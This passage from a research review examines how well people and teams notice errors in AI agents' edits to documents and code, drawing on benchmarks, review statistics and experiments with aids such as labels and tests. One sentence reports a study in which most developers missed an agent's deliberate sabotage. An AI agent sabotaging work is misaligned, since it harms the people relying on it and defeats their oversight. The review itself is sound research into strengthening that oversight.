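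Feedback can also increase the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told people after every image whether they were right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Ben rarely learns straight away whether he has missed an error, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity affects him.

### When has a team noticed?

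Researchers distinguish *team* situation awareness, which is everything the members know between them, from *shared* situation awareness, which is the part they have in common. Neither shows whether the person who needed to know something found out in time. Ben doesn't need to know about every comma on Carla's page, and if Ana notices a mistake there but says nothing, it doesn't help Carla.

Suppose an agent puts a wrong date on Carla's page, which she will send to the directors at noon. Ana, Ben and Carla each independently have a 40 per cent chance of noticing if they look. When Carla notices, it is after noon half the time. In the second column below, each person independently skips the check half the time, assuming someone else has looked. In the third, a "reviewed" tick appears on half of all days, and on those days everyone trusts it and skips the check.

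| Chance that the error is noticed by | Everyone looks | Each person skips half the checks | A tick makes everyone skip on half the days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person | 78.4% | 48.8% | 39.2% |
| All three | 6.4% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Carla | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Carla, before noon | 20% | 10% | 10% |

A researcher could truthfully report any figure in the first column as the team's rate of noticing. The last two columns show why testing people separately isn't enough. In both, each person notices 20 per cent of the time, but the team notices less often when everyone skips the same checks. Nobody would notice anything if the tick appeared every day.

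People sometimes search just as hard when someone else is also checking. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated medical images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a supposed team of two. When partners couldn't see each other's marks, they searched as hard as people working alone. Together, pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for one person, but they raised more false alarms.

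In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, though not significantly less than people working alone. The pairs still found more targets than individuals. But Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than one person. A team therefore has to measure the benefit of a second reader in the setting where it will rely on one.

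### A proposed study

The following proposed design would compare two displays of agents' work, an ordinary activity feed and a view that groups changes by the person they affect. Both would draw on the same records.

1. Recruit 60 teams of three and randomly assign half to each display. Each team uses only one, because finding a planted error could make people more suspicious when they tried the other.
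2. Give every team the same project for five days. Each member looks after some of the files and has other work to finish. An agent makes 200 changes, including four planted errors and four surprising but correct changes.
3. For each error, decide in advance who needs to know, by when, and what they should do. Tell participants beforehand that the study may not reveal its full purpose until the end, and give no feedback on missed errors until then.
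4. As the main result, count how often the right person identifies the error before the deadline. Report false alarms beside it, and record separately whether anyone detected the error, whether the right person understood it, and whether that person acted.
5. Give half the teams in each group short quizzes at unpredictable times, first with the files hidden and then with the display available. Ask about an error only after its deadline, so that the question can't help anyone catch it. The other teams show whether the quizzes themselves change how people work.
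6. Record reading time, the other work people finish, and their confidence in each answer. A display that helps people catch errors by taking up half the day may not be worth using.
7. Publish the analysis plan before starting, and compare teams instead of treating every person and every change as independent.

Spreading the errors across teams keeps them at 2 per cent of changes and gives 120 chances to catch one for each display. If results within a team are only weakly correlated (0.1), the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in the main result from 45 to 65 per cent. It would probably miss a smaller improvement that a team might still find useful. Five days is also too short to show whether people stop reading the display once it is no longer new, so some teams should keep using it for several months.

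## Do people notice what agents changed, and what helps them?

Most existing studies are smaller than the one proposed above, and many concern code. They suggest that people miss a large share of agents' errors even when researchers ask them to look. Some aids make people faster or more confident without helping them catch more errors.

### How much is there to notice?

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how well models preserve the documents they edit. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which is expensive to produce. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that a model can reverse:

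1. The model receives a real document and an instruction, such as splitting a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense.
2. In a new session, it receives those files and the reverse instruction, to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. Software compares the merged ledger with the original. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g in a recipe, but a change from 200 g to 800 g lowers the score sharply.
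4. The model carries on with other pairs of edits until it has completed ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

The 19 models lost about half of the content on average, and the three strongest lost about a quarter.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
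| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

The last column shows how many runs had a single round trip that lowered the score by ten points or more. These large losses account for about 80 per cent of all the damage. In other round trips, the models often returned the document almost intact. Ana could therefore check several edits, find nothing wrong, and stop checking just before the agent badly damages the file. The strongest models also tended to alter content, while weaker models more often deleted it. An altered figure is probably harder to spot than a missing page.

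Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. The researchers' standard for reliable delegation was a score of at least 98 per cent after 20 interactions, and the best model met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. An agent that a team has learned to trust with Python may therefore not be as reliable with contracts.

DELEGATE-52 measures errors but doesn't test whether people would notice them. Nobody checks the document between steps, so an early mistake stays in it. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by an average of six points, though the setup was basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says commercial systems can reduce such errors with extra checks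 and specialised tools.

No results on the benchmark seem to be public for models released since then. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 per cent over 16 months of releases, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate for today's best models.

Agents' code may contain no more bugs than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merged pull requests from agents and people. A smaller share of the agents' pull requests contained a change that later led to a bug, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four periods studied. The comparison excludes rejected pull requests, so it doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers had to deal with before code was merged.

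### How often does anyone look?

People have to open a change to notice an error in it. Estes and colleagues cite two studies of how often anyone reviews agents' pull requests, and the findings seem to disagree at first.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found that 61 per cent had no review. Other AI agents alone reviewed 59 per cent of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing only about 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

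This doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and about 31 per cent of human-written ones. But about 17 per cent of the human-written pull requests were reviewed by people alone, compared with 6 per cent of the agents'. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error. Some of the others were remarks such as "thanks", which don't show that anyone read the code.

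*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) counted the merged pull requests that received no comment or review from anyone except their creator and AI bots.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged without outside feedback |
|---|---|
| An agent, under its own account | 2% |
| A person working with an agent | 79% |
| A person working alone | 20% |

The way Gao and colleagues counted feedback probably explains part of the reassuring 2 per cent figure. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, comments from Ana, who delegated the work, count as outside feedback, but if she opens it herself, they don't. The table may therefore partly reflect whose account the agent used rather than how many people looked at the pull request.

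Newcomers who worked with an agent received the least feedback. When contributors who had written none of a project's existing code used an agent, about 87 per cent of their merged pull requests had no outside feedback, according to the study's detailed results (the figure in its abstract is roughly 80 per cent). Projects merged them after an average of about four hours, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers working alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used agents for easy jobs, which would need less discussion. Someone may also have read a change without commenting, which the project's records wouldn't show.

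When people do review agents' code, they seem to put in at least as much work as they do for human-written code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but they described much the same range of checks for both. The survey answers are self-reported, so they may not match what reviewers do when they are busy.

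### What do people catch when they look?

The most detailed evidence comes from the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

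Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got. Participants did the tasks in two rounds and saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the second round.

| How far participants got with the hidden defects | First round, 36 tasks | Second round, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
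| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants nearly always did some extra checking, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor vaguely asking the agent to check its work would reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence like this but didn't realise what it meant.

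Participants were also often confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. It might therefore be more useful for a tool to ask Ana what she checked than whether she is sure.

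In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people judged a web-browsing agent's answers somewhat more accurately with a checklist added to its ordinary trace, but they didn't catch more of the wrong answers. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display. They also imply that participants rejected two of 24 correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the checklist, which accounts for the whole difference in accuracy.

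Errors were far more common in both experiments than in most offices. In the programming tasks, the agent's code started with a defect two thirds of the time. Because errors are rarer at work, people would probably be worse at noticing them there.

Evidence about documents is more limited. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners revised AI-written audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind people what a video shows. One draft misdescribed where someone had drawn a circle on a picture of a neuron, and only two of 15 editors changed the description. Most editors did restore an instruction that was obviously missing from the description of a cooking video. The study compared only a few drafts, but the pattern fits Carla's problem, since she has little reason to stop at one wrong detail in a fluent sentence.

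For data analysis, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of agents on three real experiments. The person detected 12 per cent of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. These figures cover only errors that somebody eventually caught, and another agent may have found an error before the person could, so they aren't hit rates like the ones above. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person more often noticed that a result made no scientific sense, especially from graphs.

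People may do even worse when an agent does damage deliberately. In a study by Ye and colleagues, cited by Long and colleagues, 94 per cent of developers failed to detect an agent's sabotage.

### Which aids help people catch more?

Teams can choose from several aids, but few researchers have measured whether they improve detection.

| Aid | Measured effect on time or confidence | Measured effect on errors caught |
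|---|---|---|
| A label showing that AI wrote the code | Up to 60% more time looking at it | None measured |
| Highlighted changes | No separate test | No separate test |
| A list of requirements and assumptions, linked to evidence | Quicker rejection of wrong answers, but more confidence in missed errors | No change: 13 of 24 with or without it |
| Tests | High confidence after passing tests, even with a defect present | People readily noticed defects that made tests fail, but fixed only 39% of those that didn't |
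| A second model as reviewer | Faster decisions in some projects | The best model alone found 64–80% of known bugs, but its effect on people is unclear |

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants were common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others, so differences in the code itself couldn't explain any difference in how participants reviewed labelled and unlabelled code.

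Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds for one 25-line passage, an increase of 60 per cent. Many said they read labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as in unlabelled code, which suggests they read it in no more detail. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used this in their review. Some compared the code with the prompt, which they couldn't have done if the label had read only "AI-generated".

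Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them. An earlier study they cite linked longer looks at faulty code with finding more bugs. But the people who checked circuit boards after a robot spent about as much time looking as those working alone, and found fewer defects. Extra time spent looking is therefore weak evidence that a label helps.

Labels may affect writing in a similar way. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited AI-generated abstracts more heavily when they knew AI had written them. Heavier editing might remove mistakes, or it might only replace phrases that sound like AI.

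**Highlights, lists and links.** There seems to be no controlled test of whether highlighting an agent's changes in a document helps people find the wrong ones, which is surprising because highlighting is probably the first thing most editors would add. The nearest evidence is the web-browsing experiment, which combined the checklist with highlighted passages, highlighted screenshots and links to the evidence. People who had all of these rejected wrong answers faster but caught no more of them.

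The package may still help in ways the experiment didn't detect. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have helped them with either display. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested all the package's features together, so harm from the misleading green ticks could have offset a benefit from the list of assumptions. Pu and colleagues' trial of their Sidecar panel doesn't establish the value of such lists either, because the researchers didn't plant errors for participants to find.

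Failing tests had the clearest effect. In the coding experiment, participants readily identified defects that made the supplied checks fail, partly because a comment beside the failure described the problem. Passing tests helped much less. One participant had been warned that the checks were incomplete but said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't cover one of the requirements, wrote a test for it, and found the defect.

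The experiment had no version without tests, so it can't show whether passing tests made people less careful. It does suggest an easy improvement: listing the requirements that no test covers. For Ana's documents, software could run a few simple checks, such as whether every price matches Ben's spreadsheet. A failed check would show her where to look. Even if every check passes, the report should list the contract terms as unchecked.

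A second model can review changes for bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on pull requests that had introduced real bugs. The best reviewer found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review the project carried out. The reviewer did worse with less severe bugs and with those that required reasoning about distant parts of the code.

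These scores don't account for false alarms. A reviewer succeeded if any of its top five comments identified the bug, even if the other four were useless. Someone would still have to read all five, and developers rejected more than half of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to. The benchmark also includes only bugs that people eventually found.

The scores measure what a model finds, but the effect on a team depends on what people then do. Suppose Ana would catch 40 per cent of the errors alone, and a model independently catches 64 per cent. Together they catch about 78 per cent. If Ana stops looking because the model has already checked, the total falls to 64 per cent. That is still more than she would catch alone, but every error the model misses now goes unnoticed.

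Real projects show less benefit than the benchmark might suggest. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in which reviews involving agents sometimes reached decisions faster but were no better in quality. They also cite evidence that over 95 per cent of agents' review comments concern defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also help one another understand the change. If a model finds a bug and an agent fixes it, the code improves without anyone on the team learning what changed.

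### What changes the result?

**Expertise** helped participants fix hidden defects in the coding experiment. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the pricing work, this suggests giving the spreadsheet to Ben, who knows how its formulas work, rather than to whoever uses agents most. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest, so the task mattered at least as much as the person.

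**Familiarity** with an agent that usually succeeds may make people less careful. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop matches what people said in earlier interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*. One person described examining an AI tool's work at first, then no longer doing so: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

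**Feedback** may counteract this. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They didn't check more often the second time, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice or suspicion could explain some of the improvement, since one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". It's hard to tell better judgement from greater wariness without knowing how often people also began to doubt correct code. A team could still try this with little effort by showing reviewers the errors they missed last month.

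**Time pressure** is the least certain of these influences. People in the interviews said they checked less when they were in a hurry, but none of these experiments compared people given different amounts of time. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on fixing a defect they had already found, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped on the other tasks.
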